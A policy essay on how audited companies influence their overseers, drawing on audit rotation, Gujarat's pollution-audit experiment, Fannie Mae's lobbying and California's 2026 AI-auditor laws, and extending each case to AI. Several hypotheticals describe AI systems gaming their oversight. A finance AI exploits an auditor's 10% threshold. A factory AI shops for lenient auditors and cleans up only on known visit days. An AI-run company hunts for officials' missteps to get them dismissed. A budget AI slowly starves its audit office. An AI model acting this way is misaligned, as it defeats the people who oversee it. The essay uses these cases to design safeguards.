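Overseers have institutional memory as well. Audit firms keep working papers, and the NRC's *Resident Inspector Site Turnover* (2025) sets out how outgoing inspectors transfer their duties and help their successors get to know the site. The NRC's *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026) plans for about three months of overlap between outgoing and incoming inspectors at certain nuclear fuel facilities. But a handover that covers the plant's condition may leave out how its staff have learned to deal with inspectors, especially if the outgoing inspector never noticed.

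Some uses of the organization's record would be harmless. If it shows that auditors always ask for bank confirmations, the company can have them ready on the first day. The record becomes an influence channel when the company uses it to decide what it can leave out or how to phrase a weak explanation.

### A fifth-year handover

Suppose AI systems run the finance department of an industrial pump manufacturer, and the company's lead audit partner, Ruth, is finishing her fifth year. The finance system has logged 1,500 of her questions. They show that she asks about the warranty reserve, the money set aside for future repairs, whenever it changes by more than 10% in a year. She accepts smaller changes if a one-page engineering memo comes with them. She has never asked for repair costs by factory.

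Daniel takes over in year six. He has shadowed Ruth for a few months and read her working papers, so he knows how the company calculates the reserve. Ruth did not tell him about the 10% pattern because she was never aware of it. The finance system can start by assuming that his habits are like hers, since they work for the same firm and follow the same methods, and adjust as he asks questions. If a smaller reserve would make the company look more profitable, the system could cut it by 9% in each of two years, with a memo each time. The reserve would then be about 17% lower, though neither cut would have crossed Ruth's threshold. This could happen without anyone planning it if the company had trained the system to get its accounts approved with few questions.

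Daniel might still ask for repair costs by factory in his first month and discover that the reserve is too small. A fresh look can therefore work even against a company that keeps a record of everything. But by year eight, the system may have as much information about his habits as it had about Ruth's. Ruth can return in year eleven, after five years away. She will have forgotten most of the details of her earlier audits by then, while the company will still have all 1,500 questions.

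Section 203 limits how long partners serve but does not restrict what a client may record about them. Lawmakers could require the company to give each incoming partner its record of dealings with her predecessors. That would narrow the gap, although she would have to trust that the record was complete.

Another approach is to make overseers harder to predict. Under the NRC's reactor manual, each site must receive at least 50 hours of night and weekend inspections a year, and inspectors are already supposed to avoid a predictable schedule for them. An AI running a plant might still find a pattern in ten years of entry logs that the inspectors had missed. If the NRC drew the inspection times by lottery, even a complete record of past visits would not help the AI predict the next one.

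### Rotating an AI overseer

An audit firm that uses an AI model to read a client's contracts and flag unusual entries can replace Ruth with Daniel and keep the same model. The firm would comply with section 203 even though the same model still did most of the reading. The NRC's limit would also fit an AI inspector poorly, because one model could monitor every plant in the country at once and would have no tour of duty at any of them to limit.

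A rotation rule for AI overseers would have to specify what must change. One option is to clear the system's memory of the client. This would remove notes such as "management's explanations of warranty costs have been reliable," which could make the system too trusting, much as experience makes a person too trusting. But a new copy of the same model has the same training and would tend to judge the same accounts the same way, so any wording that had worked on the old copy would probably work on the new one.

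A different model would offer more of a fresh look, although models from different developers may share some blind spots. It could read its predecessor's entire file in minutes, but the audit firm would have to test the new model before relying on it. The file would also contain the predecessor's conclusions, which the new model might adopt. To reduce that risk, the firm could have the new model examine the client's original records before reading those conclusions.

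With AI, an audit firm can also get a second opinion without waiting for a rotation. Most clients couldn't afford to have two partners each audit the whole company every year, but a second model might be cheap. The firm could run both models on the same accounts and ask a human auditor to investigate the entries where their results differed.

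## Fee dependence: the Gujarat pollution-audit experiment

Term limits do little to reduce an overseer's dependence on fees. In the Indian state of Gujarat, an environmental audit firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, a stricter limit than American audit partners face. But the factory still chose and paid the firm. A firm that lost one factory after three years had to attract another, and a reputation for strictness would not help it do so.

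In 2009 and 2010, four economists and Gujarat's pollution regulator tested a system in which factories neither chose nor paid their auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that auditors became far more accurate and factories polluted less.

### Audits for less than the cost of measuring

Gujarat's High Court created the audit system in 1996 because the regulator's own inspections seemed to be failing. Each factory with high pollution potential had to hire a certified auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. On paper, an auditor who filed an inaccurate report could lose its certification, and a factory that filed no report could lose its water and electricity.

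In practice, the board's staff considered the reports too unreliable to use and reviewed most of them as a formality. Auditors and factories told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (roughly $200 to $300). Factories that disclosed what they had paid gave an average of about 24,000 rupees. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000 rupees. The researchers inferred that auditors often reported numbers without taking the measurements.

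### The new system

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- **Random assignment.** The researchers assigned each factory an auditor, which it had to use.
- **Central payment.** The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a pool of money raised for the study. This covered the average cost of the measurements and left a small profit.
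- **Backchecks.** Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings. They measured the same pollutants in the same places, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **A bonus for accuracy, in the second year only.** The half of auditors whose readings best matched the backchecks received 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter received 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

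Near the end of the second year, the colleges also visited a sample of factories under the old system, without warning the factories' auditors. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with independent readings under both systems. Some audit firms worked under both at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year.

### What changed

Auditors under the old system reported suspiciously many readings just below the legal limit. The table shows what share of readings for suspended particulate matter, an air pollutant, fell between 75% and 100% of the limit.

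| | Auditors' reports | Backchecks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, 59% of backchecks were above the particulate limit, compared with 7% of the auditors' readings. The backchecks did not show the auditors' cluster of readings just under the limit, as they would have if factories had been aiming for that level to save money. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

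The new system reduced such false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, but did not end them, as the 39% in the table suggests. Audit firms working under both systems were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a factory under the new system, so the improvement did not come only from replacing worse auditors with better ones.

Pollution itself also fell. About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution at factories under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the four economists' own research network, puts the reduction at 28%. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories, so the share of readings within the limits barely rose. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the board punishes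 violations. It rarely closed or disconnected a factory that was slightly over a limit, but it threatened or took such action in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit.

The size of the reduction is less certain than the change in reporting. A few factories under the old system had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers had reason to think the high readings were genuine, since the same factories had polluted heavily before.

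More frequent inspections had a weaker effect. In a parallel experiment, retired board staff raised the number of inspections at randomly chosen factories from about two to four a year. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report for the study's funder, gives preliminary results showing more citations for violations but no significant fall in pollution.

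### How much was due to the payment rule?

The experiment cannot isolate the effect of central payment, because every factory under the new system received the whole package. The researchers had too few factories to test each part separately. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. A factory that could still choose its auditor would look for a lenient one, even if somebody else paid. Without backchecks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still accept a bribe. Central payment might therefore do little alone but still be an important part of the package.

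An earlier draft, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2012), models the argument more precisely. An auditor who files a false report has a probability *q* of being caught and losing future business worth *V*. If the auditor isn't caught, word spreads among factories that it is lenient, which brings in extra business worth *D*. A factory that can pay more for a false report must therefore offer a premium of at least *qV* − *D*. It will prefer an honest report only if this premium exceeds the fine, *F*, that an honest report would bring. With a flat fee, the factory can't offer a premium, so the auditor reports honestly as long as *qV* is at least as large as *D*.

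With made-up values of 400,000 rupees for *V*, 20,000 for *D* and 100,000 for *F*, the chance of getting caught must exceed 30% if the factory can vary the payment, but it need only exceed 5% if the fee is flat. In this model, who pays matters only because the payer may be able to withhold the fee or add to it. According to the draft, factories in the experiment could still have paid auditors secretly.

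There is some evidence on the other parts. When the bonus began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to what they reported under the old one. The researchers did not randomize the bonus, but the timing suggests that it had a separate effect. On assignment, Italy began in 2011 to replace municipal auditors chosen by mayors with auditors drawn at random, according to an early abstract of a study of the reform. In *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, Vannutelli (2022) found that municipalities' budget surpluses and debt repayments improved, most of all where auditors had been at greatest risk of capture. Her results concern who chose the auditors, so they provide little evidence on what central payment would add.

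A direct test of fee dependence would randomly assign an auditor to every factory, fix the auditor's fee, backcheck the audits, and make only half the factories pay the fee themselves.

### What India adopted

Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state in 2015, using software so that neither auditors nor the board's staff could influence the match. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, by 3ie, which helped fund the study, describes a predetermined fee as part of the change. But J-PAL reports that the factories pay it, so the state seems to have kept the flat fee and dropped the central pool. By the logic of the model, this could work nearly as well as keeping both, provided a factory can't delay payment until it likes the report. J-PAL gives no figures on the accuracy of audits since then.

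India's national government followed with the Environment Audit Rules, issued in August 2025 (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025). Rule 13 requires auditors to be assigned at random, but rule 14 leaves the audit fee and how it is paid to later guidelines. The rules also list audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" (the company behind the project) among an auditor's tasks. It is unclear how this fits with random assignment. If companies could pick their own auditors, much of the old problem would return.

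### Rules that leave the client paying

The European Union and the United States let companies pay their financial auditors but restrict the payments. EU Regulation 537/2014 applies to auditors of listed companies, banks and insurers. It bans fees that depend on the result of the audit. If one such client supplies more than 15% of an auditor's total fees for three years in a row, the auditor must discuss the risk with the client's audit committee, a group of board members who oversee the audit. If the share stays above 15%, the committee can let the auditor continue for up to two more years. The regulation also caps fees for permitted non-audit work, such as consulting, at 70% of the client's average audit fee over the previous three years.

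The 15% rule assumes that the danger comes from one large client, but in Gujarat the danger could arise without one. Each audit team could take up to 15 factories, so a firm with one fully booked team and equal fees would have earned less than 7% of its audit income from each factory. The firm could have passed a 15% test for every factory and still depended on its reputation for leniency among all of them.

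Section 201 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act addresses a different temptation, going easy on an audit to win more lucrative work from the same client. It bans an audit firm from providing its audit clients with services such as bookkeeping, valuations, internal auditing and the design of financial information systems. Some of these bans also keep auditors from reviewing their own work. Tax advice is still allowed if the audit committee approves it. The section assumes that an audit fee alone is a manageable temptation, but Gujarat's auditors filed false reports for fees too low to cover an honest audit.

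Financial auditing differs from Gujarat's system in ways that should help. It is dominated by a few large firms with valuable reputations to protect, and American auditors also face inspections and frequent lawsuits. Duflo and colleagues accept that a concentrated market can encourage better audits, but consider it insufficient without oversight. Because of these differences, their 29% figure can't be used to estimate how often financial auditors misreport, but it does show how badly a system can fail when clients choose and pay the auditor and hardly anyone checks the results.

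### An AI-run factory

A payment has the same effect whoever sends it, so an AI-run factory could use this channel as easily as any other factory. Under Gujarat's old system, the AI might even have used it better. A human manager hears by word of mouth which auditors are lenient. An AI purchasing system with access to past audit reports could look for auditors whose readings cluster just below the limits and ask all of them for a price. A system trained only to keep down the combined cost of audits and fines would tend to do this without being told to.

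Random assignment and central payment would work as well against a purchasing system as against a human manager, because the system could not choose its auditor or negotiate the fee. It could still bribe a human auditor from an account it controls, but backchecks would make taking the bribe riskier for the auditor.

With or without the reforms, factories knew the dates of audit visits in advance, so they could switch on their filters or run their boilers at a lower load that day. An AI running a factory could do this for every visit without forgetting. Changing who pays the auditor wouldn't prevent this, but unannounced audits would.

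### When the auditor is an AI system

With an AI auditor, the company that sells or operates it is the one that depends on fees. If factories could choose and pay for an AI audit service, Gujarat's old market could return, with software vendors in place of audit firms. Leniency would also take less work, because a vendor could change one threshold for every client at once, while an audit firm has to invent readings for each factory.

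The vendor might do this without meaning to please polluters. Factories have reason to complain about false alarms but not about missed violations, so engineers who responded to complaints would gradually make the system more lenient.

If a regulator chose and paid the vendor, the factories would lose that leverage. But random assignment, like rotation, would achieve little if every audit firm used the same model. Backchecks would be easier to adapt, since a technician with a probe can check an AI system's reading just as they would check a person's. A regulator could also tie the vendor's payment to the backcheck results.

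Fee caps carry over poorly, because a vendor may earn money from the client for things unrelated to the audit. In an invented example, a shipping company pays an audit firm €4 million a year, 8% of the firm's €50 million in total fees. The firm does most of its checking with a model from an AI developer whose group has revenue of €200 million. The shipping company also uses the developer's models and computing in its own business.

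| Payment (invented figures) | Amount | Does a 15% cap on the audit firm's fees count it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shipping company to audit firm, for the audit | €4 million | Yes |
| Audit firm to developer, for model use on this audit | €1 million | No |
| Shipping company to developer, for its own model use | €24 million | No |
| Shipping company to developer's cloud subsidiary, for computing | €15 million | No |

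The audit firm is well below the cap. But the developer's group receives €40 million, or 20% of its revenue, through its dealings with the shipping company and the audit. The group has much more to lose than the audit firm if the shipping company is unhappy, and it controls the model that reads the accounts. Section 201 would not help either, because it restricts the audit firm's services, not the developer's.

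Lawmakers could count every payment from the client's group to any company that builds, operates or hosts the auditor's model. Tracing payments this way would also be useful for the AI auditors covered by California's 2026 rules and for outside evaluators such as METR. India's 2025 rules are stricter than a cap in one respect, because they bar an auditor from being a "contractual associate outside the audit" of the company it checks. But this ban applies to registered auditors, who must be certified individuals or firms made up of them, so it probably doesn't cover a developer that only rents out a model.

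Even a wider cap would miss a very large developer, because the same €40 million would be only 0.2% of €20 billion in revenue. If such a developer sold models to thousands of companies that its auditing model also checked, it would be in much the same position as Gujarat's auditors. It could lose any single client without serious harm, but it would have good reason to avoid a reputation for strictness.

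## Budget and removal threats: Fannie Mae's regulator and Trump v. Slaughter

Fannie Mae, which buys home loans from American lenders under a charter from Congress, could not choose its regulator. In 1992, Congress created the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) to supervise Fannie Mae and its competitor, Freddie Mac. The two companies had to cover OFHEO's costs regardless of its findings. But OFHEO could spend the money only after Congress approved its budget each year, so either company could try to weaken OFHEO by lobbying Congress to limit that budget.

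In May 2006, Fannie Mae's regulator, OFHEO, published a 340-page report on the company's accounting that also reconstructs its lobbying against OFHEO. The agency had a stake in this account, but much of it rests on the company's emails and on a lobbyist's handwritten notes and sworn testimony.

### How Fannie Mae went after its regulator

OFHEO considered the yearly budget process a political victory for Fannie Mae, which worked to preserve it. A January 2000 memo to chief executive Franklin Raines lists "keeping OFHEO in the appropriations process" among the things to ask for. OFHEO believed the company wanted a regulator so short of money that it would have to rely on Fannie Mae's information and expertise.

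The conflict intensified in July 2003, when OFHEO began a special examination of Fannie Mae's accounts. For the 2004 budget, Fannie Mae's lobbyists helped congressional staff write a clause that required OFHEO to spend at least 60% of its money on examinations and other safety work. The clause then gave the inspector general of the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), OFHEO's parent department, a reason to investigate whether OFHEO had complied, and his office concluded that it had.

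In April 2004, the inspector general received a letter from Congress requesting another investigation, this time into whether OFHEO had leaked confidential information about the examination. OFHEO later found a nearly identical draft on Fannie Mae's computers. Its report dates the draft April 15, almost two weeks before the letter went out, but a footnote gives March 15. The April date is more plausible because the letter included a complaint about a March 31 press release, according to National Mortgage News' *Senator Seeks Probe of OFHEO*. Duane Duncan, Fannie Mae's chief lobbyist, confirmed under oath that the request had come from the company.

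The letter's official author was Senator Kit Bond of Missouri. He chaired the Senate subcommittee that handled HUD's budget, as CFO's *Fannie, Bond Lobbied on Investigation* (2006) points out.

According to National Mortgage News' *Did OFHEO Seek to Embarrass Fannie*, the inspector general found in his October 2004 report that OFHEO's director, Armando Falcon, had arranged the release of critical information, sometimes over his chief examiner's objections, but had acted within his authority. A federal prosecutor declined to bring charges. Duncan testified that Fannie Mae's leaders had expected the report to discredit OFHEO's findings. The law restricted the report's publication, but it appeared on a congressional website for an hour, and Fannie Mae got a copy and sent it to analysts, congressional staff and its own directors.

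The most direct attack came in September 2004, around the time OFHEO published its first findings. Fannie Mae's lobbyists tried to have the 2005 spending bill withhold $10 million from OFHEO until it had a new director. A Senate panel adopted the condition, but House and Senate negotiators later replaced it with a nonbinding call to dismiss Falcon and his deputy.

The examination continued despite this. In December 2004, the SEC agreed with OFHEO that Fannie Mae had broken accounting rules. By 2006, the estimated correction to its past results was $10.6 billion. OFHEO (2006) announced that the company had agreed to pay a $400 million penalty without admitting or denying wrongdoing.

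### Using someone else's power

Fannie Mae had no power to investigate OFHEO, withhold its money or dismiss its director, so it worked through people who did. The senator could request an investigation, the inspector general could carry it out, and Congress could attach conditions to the budget. The $10 million clause combined pressure on the budget with a threat of removal, and the company never had to threaten Falcon directly.

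These officials also had legitimate reasons to look into OFHEO. A spokesman for Senator Kit Bond told reporters that the senator wanted a strong regulator and that OFHEO had been "simply ineffective." Bond's office also cited testimony that OFHEO's staff had opposed sending Fannie Mae a critical letter before the examination was complete. An overseer can deserve scrutiny even when the company it supervises has requested that scrutiny, and legislators would learn less if companies could not complain.

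OFHEO called the lobbying an "unsafe and unsound" practice, a term financial supervisors use for conduct that endangers a firm. It could do so because it supervised Fannie Mae's management in general. American companies are otherwise mostly free to lobby against their regulators. Rules on budgets and removal therefore let companies complain about an overseer but limit what the officials who hear the complaint can do to it.

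### Funding outside yearly appropriations

By late 2006, OFHEO was describing its own regulatory framework as "relatively weak." Congress replaced OFHEO with the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) in the Housing and Economic Recovery Act of 2008. FHFA's director sets an annual assessment to cover the agency's reasonable costs, and the companies it regulates must pay it. The agency can spend this money without an appropriation, so Congress has no yearly funding bill for the agency in which to insert a clause like the one about the $10 million.

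The companies still pay their overseer, as Gujarat's factories do, but they cannot refuse to pay or choose another one. Congress keeps some leverage because it can change the law. In 2025, for example, it nearly halved the maximum that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, another agency outside the annual appropriations process, could draw from the Federal Reserve. But such a change requires a new statute, while OFHEO's opponents could try to restrict its budget every year.

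It is hard to tell how well FHFA's funding would have withstood Fannie Mae's old lobbying operation. In September 2008, less than two months after the law passed, FHFA took control of the company and ordered it to stop lobbying.

The 2008 law also allowed the President to remove FHFA's director only for cause. The Supreme Court struck down that protection in 2021, as Ballotpedia notes. The President can now fire the director at any time, even though lobbyists can't easily influence the agency's budget.

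### Removal protection and *Trump v. Slaughter*

Until recently, the heads of many American regulators had stronger protection. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, has five commissioners with staggered seven-year terms. The statute allowed the President to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." The Supreme Court upheld this limit in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, reasoning that the FTC's work was mostly "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" rather than executive. Dozens of other agencies have similar rules.

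President Trump nevertheless removed FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter, arguing that such limits are unconstitutional. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court agreed 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains the reasoning. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, began with Article II of the Constitution, which gives "the executive power" to a single President. In his view, any executive power an officer uses belongs to the President, who must be able to control the officer by removing her. The Constitution does not mention removal, so Roberts also relied on history, including the First Congress's 1789 debates on creating the first executive departments.

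Roberts then noted that the FTC issues binding regulations, decides cases against private parties and sues in federal court. He considered all of these executive functions, which left no basis for the 1935 distinction. According to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), he wrote that independent agencies are not "free of the President."

Justice Sotomayor's dissent, which Justices Kagan and Jackson joined, treated the Constitution's silence on removal as a reason for caution. She argued that its drafters did not debate the subject and that early judges and commentators disagreed about it. She also argued that the majority was upsetting an arrangement that dated to the creation of the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887.

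Sotomayor and Justice Gorsuch, who joined the majority, both suggested that Congress might never have given these agencies such broad powers without the protections. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that Gorsuch's remedy was to return the agencies' legislative and judicial powers to Congress and the courts. But he noted that Congress might need enough votes to override a veto, since few Presidents would willingly give up the power.

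### The exception for the Federal Reserve

On the same day, the Court let Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, stay in office while her lawsuit over Trump's attempt to fire her continued. Roberts also wrote that 5–4 decision, *Trump v. Cook* (2026). In August 2025, FHFA's director had posted a letter on social media that accused Cook of mortgage fraud. Trump demanded her resignation and, within days, became the first President to try to fire a Fed governor.

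Roberts held that the Fed's removal protection is constitutional because the United States has a long tradition of independent central banking. He cited as precedents the First and Second Banks of the United States, which mostly answered to private stockholders. He also mentioned that Congress does not control the Fed's budget.

The Court decided the case on procedural grounds. A governor has a right to notice of the charges and a chance to answer them, and Cook had received neither. The Court also rejected the government's claim that judges may not review the President's reasons. It did not fully define "cause," but it set a substantial threshold that depends partly on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job. Roberts argued that without such limits, any past or present misstep could become a pretext for removal, and a governor would know this when she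 decided how to vote. The same worry keeps a city auditor from criticizing a mayor who can fire her.

The Court did not decide whether Trump may still remove Cook for cause (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). In *Slaughter*, the dissenters asked why only an agency that influences monetary policy should be exempt from the general rule, and how closely the Fed must resemble its historical predecessors to stay exempt. The Fed's governors also supervise banks, so the exception covers more than interest rates.

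### Who is still protected

The two rulings and the 2021 decision on FHFA leave removal protection in the following state.

| Official | Can the President remove them at will? |
|---|---|
| FTC commissioners | Yes |
| FHFA's director | Yes |
| Members of similar commissions that use executive power | Probably |
| Federal Reserve governors | No. He needs cause and must give notice and a hearing |
| Judges of the Tax Court and the Court of Federal Claims | The Court left this open |
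| Lower-ranking officers whom agency heads appoint | The Court left this open |

In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court sent the case back to the federal appeals court in Washington. *Supreme Court Rules FTC Commissioner Can Be Fired*, an analysis by the law firm Keller and Heckman, predicts that similar cases will be decided in the President's favor, including one about the Consumer Product Safety Commission. Members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission are also exposed to removal. Trump dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025, the same year Hanson voted for longer tours for plant inspectors.

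Most plant inspectors and bank examiners rank well below a commissioner. The ruling didn't settle whether Congress can still protect lower-ranking officers, and the Congressional Research Service thinks the ruling's reasoning could affect job protections in the civil service. If those protections fell, a company could try to have a strict inspector dismissed without persuading anyone to replace the head of the agency.

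Congress could also limit a President's influence over a commission by requiring a quorum or a supermajority vote. At a commission split three to two between the parties, a four-vote requirement would force the majority to win over at least one member of the minority. But such rules can also stop an agency from acting. If a commission has too few members to vote, companies that want to avoid enforcement benefit.

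### An AI-run company with the same complaint

Funding and removal rules restrict whoever controls the overseer's budget or can dismiss the overseer, so they work equally well against human and AI lobbyists. If Fannie Mae had used AI systems to write its letters in 2004, Congress would still have had to approve the $10 million condition. An AI-run company would need to influence the same officials, and it could lawfully do much of this through political spending, advice and selective information.

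To influence a regulator's budget, an AI system would probably hire human lobbyists. Fannie Mae's lobbyists relied on long-standing relationships with congressional staff, which would be hard for an AI system to replace with email. But a company can pay experienced lobbyists even if an AI system chose them, and federal bribery law does not cover ordinary lobbying.

Advice would take an AI system less work to produce than it took Fannie Mae. The system could draft a separate request for an investigation for every member of Congress, tailored to the member's known concerns. It could also search an entire spending bill for places to insert something like the 60% requirement. That clause was useful to Fannie Mae because it sounded reasonable, and a legislator could support it without wanting to weaken OFHEO.

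Cook's case shows how information can prompt an attempt to remove an official. The accusation came from another government official, not from a bank that the Fed supervises. But an AI-run company could search property records, court files and old interviews for missteps by every official who oversees it, then send the damaging findings to whoever can dismiss those officials. Everything it sent might be true, but it could leave out the explanations and any similar missteps by officials it preferred to keep.

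A right to respond is a good defense against this, because the overseer can supply what the company left out. Fed governors have that right, but FTC commissioners now have no comparable protection. A company that wants a commissioner gone doesn't need to find a misstep if it can convince the President that someone else would do the job better.

Training alone could produce this kind of pressure, as it could with filings to a regulator, even if no one planned to remove anyone. If the regulator conducts fewer examinations when it is busy with an inspector general's investigation, a system that a company has trained to reduce its regulatory costs will tend to write more letters that lead to those investigations. The company's managers might see only that their government relations had improved.

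Such influence could also be harder to prove. OFHEO established Fannie Mae's role from a draft on a computer, notes of phone calls and Duncan's sworn answers. An AI-run company might keep more complete records than Duncan did, or it might delete them every month. There might also be no employee who could explain under oath why it wrote a particular letter. One remedy would be to require officials to disclose when an organization has drafted any part of a request to investigate its overseer or cut the overseer's budget. Senator Bond could still have sent his letter under such a rule, but the inspector general would have known who wrote it.

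### When an agency drafts its overseer's budget

Some government agencies have leverage over their overseers' budgets without lobbying anyone. Most large federal departments have an inspector general who audits them, and the inspector general's budget request normally passes through the department. The Inspector General Act requires the President's budget to show the inspector general's original request, so Congress can see whether anyone reduced it.

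Suppose AI systems run a benefits agency and draft its budget, including $20 million a year for a human audit office. The agency has trained the budget system to reduce the cost of each claim. Audits lead to expensive corrections, so the system learns to propose 5% less for the audit office each year. After five years, the office would have about $15.5 million, nearly a quarter less. Officials who approve a budget with thousands of lines might not notice any single cut.

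A rule like the one in the Inspector General Act would help here if someone compares the two amounts and the audit office works out its own request. If the office used the agency's AI system to estimate how many auditors it needed, both amounts could shrink together, and comparing them would not reveal the problem. Congress could avoid the problem by funding the audit office through a separate account that the agency's systems cannot change.

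The agency could also weaken its auditors by delaying approval for new staff or giving their office less computing power than it needs. An outside AI supplier could gain similar power over the office by offering discounted tools and later raising the price.

### Replacing an AI overseer

The Court in *Cook* was concerned that the threat of dismissal can influence an overseer who wants to keep her job, and that an actual dismissal lets the President appoint someone he finds "more congenial." An AI overseer may not care about keeping its job, in which case the threat would affect only the people who build and operate it. But replacing an AI overseer with a more agreeable one could be far easier than replacing a commissioner, since the new version would not need Senate confirmation and could start the same day.

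An agency could replace or weaken an AI system in ways that might not look like a removal, such as installing an update, letting a contract expire, reducing the system's computing power or switching it off to save money. Tenure rules cover none of these decisions, because they protect people who hold an office, and an AI system doesn't hold one. Agencies would often have good reasons for these decisions, since older models make mistakes that newer ones avoid.

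The danger comes from repeated choices. If an agency tested a new version every year and kept whichever drew fewer complaints from industry, it could gradually become more lenient, as could a vendor that adjusts its audit software to please factories.

Removal protection also relies on the removed official to enforce it. Slaughter and Cook both went to court, and Cook kept her office as a result. An AI overseer can't sue, so someone else, such as an inspector general or the people the overseer's work protects, would need the right to challenge its replacement.

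A workable rule could require the agency to publish its reasons for replacing a model, run the old and new versions on the same cases, and explain any large drop in violations found. This would serve some of the same purpose as the notice and hearing Cook was owed. It might also fare better in US courts than a guaranteed term for an AI overseer. The majority in *Slaughter* insisted on presidential control of executive power, but the Congressional Research Service observes that the Court has never questioned Congress's authority to set general procedures for agencies' work. No court has considered how either principle applies to replacing a model.

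The rule would have to let an agency switch off a dangerously faulty system immediately. It could still require human inspectors or an earlier version to take over until the agency had justified the change, so that the organization would not go unchecked.

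## California's 2026 independence rules for auditors of AI

On September 9, 2026, California's governor signed two laws that set independence rules for auditors of AI systems. Unlike the drafters of the older rules for bank examiners and audit partners, the legislators who wrote these laws had AI in mind, but mainly as the thing being audited. The laws' wording tends to assume that the auditors are human.

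AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. These audits assess the controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. AB 1405 does not require any company to have one. According to a legislative analysis from late August, California had not yet enacted any requirement for independent audits of AI, so the register partly prepares for later laws.

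SB 813 (text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) covers independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are auditors that the agency designates as experts in assessing the risks of AI systems. The agency must publish its criteria for choosing them by January 1, 2028. No developer has to hire an IVO, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the framework as voluntary. But a developer might still want an audit, because having had one done to a recognized standard is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence in a lawsuit over harm from its AI system.

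### Which channel each clause blocks

The table matches the main independence clauses to the channels of influence they address. The "auditee" is the company under audit.

| Clause | Channel | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| AB 1405: no audit if an interest or relationship would reasonably be expected to impair independence | Any, but mainly financial and business ties | The registered auditor |
| AB 1405: no evaluating one's own work | None of the five familiar channels; it addresses self-review | The registered auditor |
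| AB 1405: no seeking or accepting a job with the auditee during the audit | Future employment | The individual who conducts the audit |
| AB 1405: no assigning people who worked for the auditee on the same subject in the past 12 months | Personal familiarity, and self-review | The registered auditor |
| SB 813: fees at market rates, but none that depend on the result | Fee dependence | The IVO |
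| SB 813: no operational or management dependence on the auditee | Control by the auditee, and possibly tool dependence | The IVO |

The first clause resembles "independence in appearance" in the accountants' code because it is based on what a relationship would reasonably be expected to do. Under this clause, reasonable pay for the audit is not "by itself" a forbidden interest. An auditor who earns most of her income from one client might still break the rule, but AB 1405 has no threshold like the European Union's 15%.

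SB 813's fee clause forbids contracts that pay more for a favorable result. That ban would not have fixed Gujarat's old system, where strict auditors risked losing clients and the market rate did not cover a proper audit. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes an Anthropic policy proposal that goes further, suggesting government or pooled funding so that evaluators can remain financially independent of any one developer. The bill does not set up such a fund.

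Neither law limits how many years an auditor may check the same company or stops a company from replacing an auditor whose findings it dislikes. But AB 1405 protects an audit firm's employees if they report violations to the state. An IVO must report each year on changes in its funding that bear on its independence, which could reveal growing reliance on one developer.

### The 12-month job ban that disappeared

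The original version of AB 1405, introduced in February 2025, included a cooling-off period that barred an auditor from taking a job with an auditee within 12 months of completing the audit. The ban applied despite a chapter of California law that generally voids noncompete agreements. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) gives the ban's purpose as "to prevent possible collusion."

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025) explains that the bill's author soon agreed to a second ban, on auditors whom the auditee had employed in the previous 12 months, to keep audits free of conflicts of interest. The ban now covers only people whose old job involved material responsibility for, or participation in, the subject of the audit, so somebody who left a developer's marketing department last month could audit its hiring software.

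The Senate removed the ban on later jobs when it rewrote the bill on August 25, 2026, five days before both houses approved the final version. Under the rule that replaced it, an individual may not "seek, solicit, negotiate for, or accept" a job with the auditee while participating in the audit.

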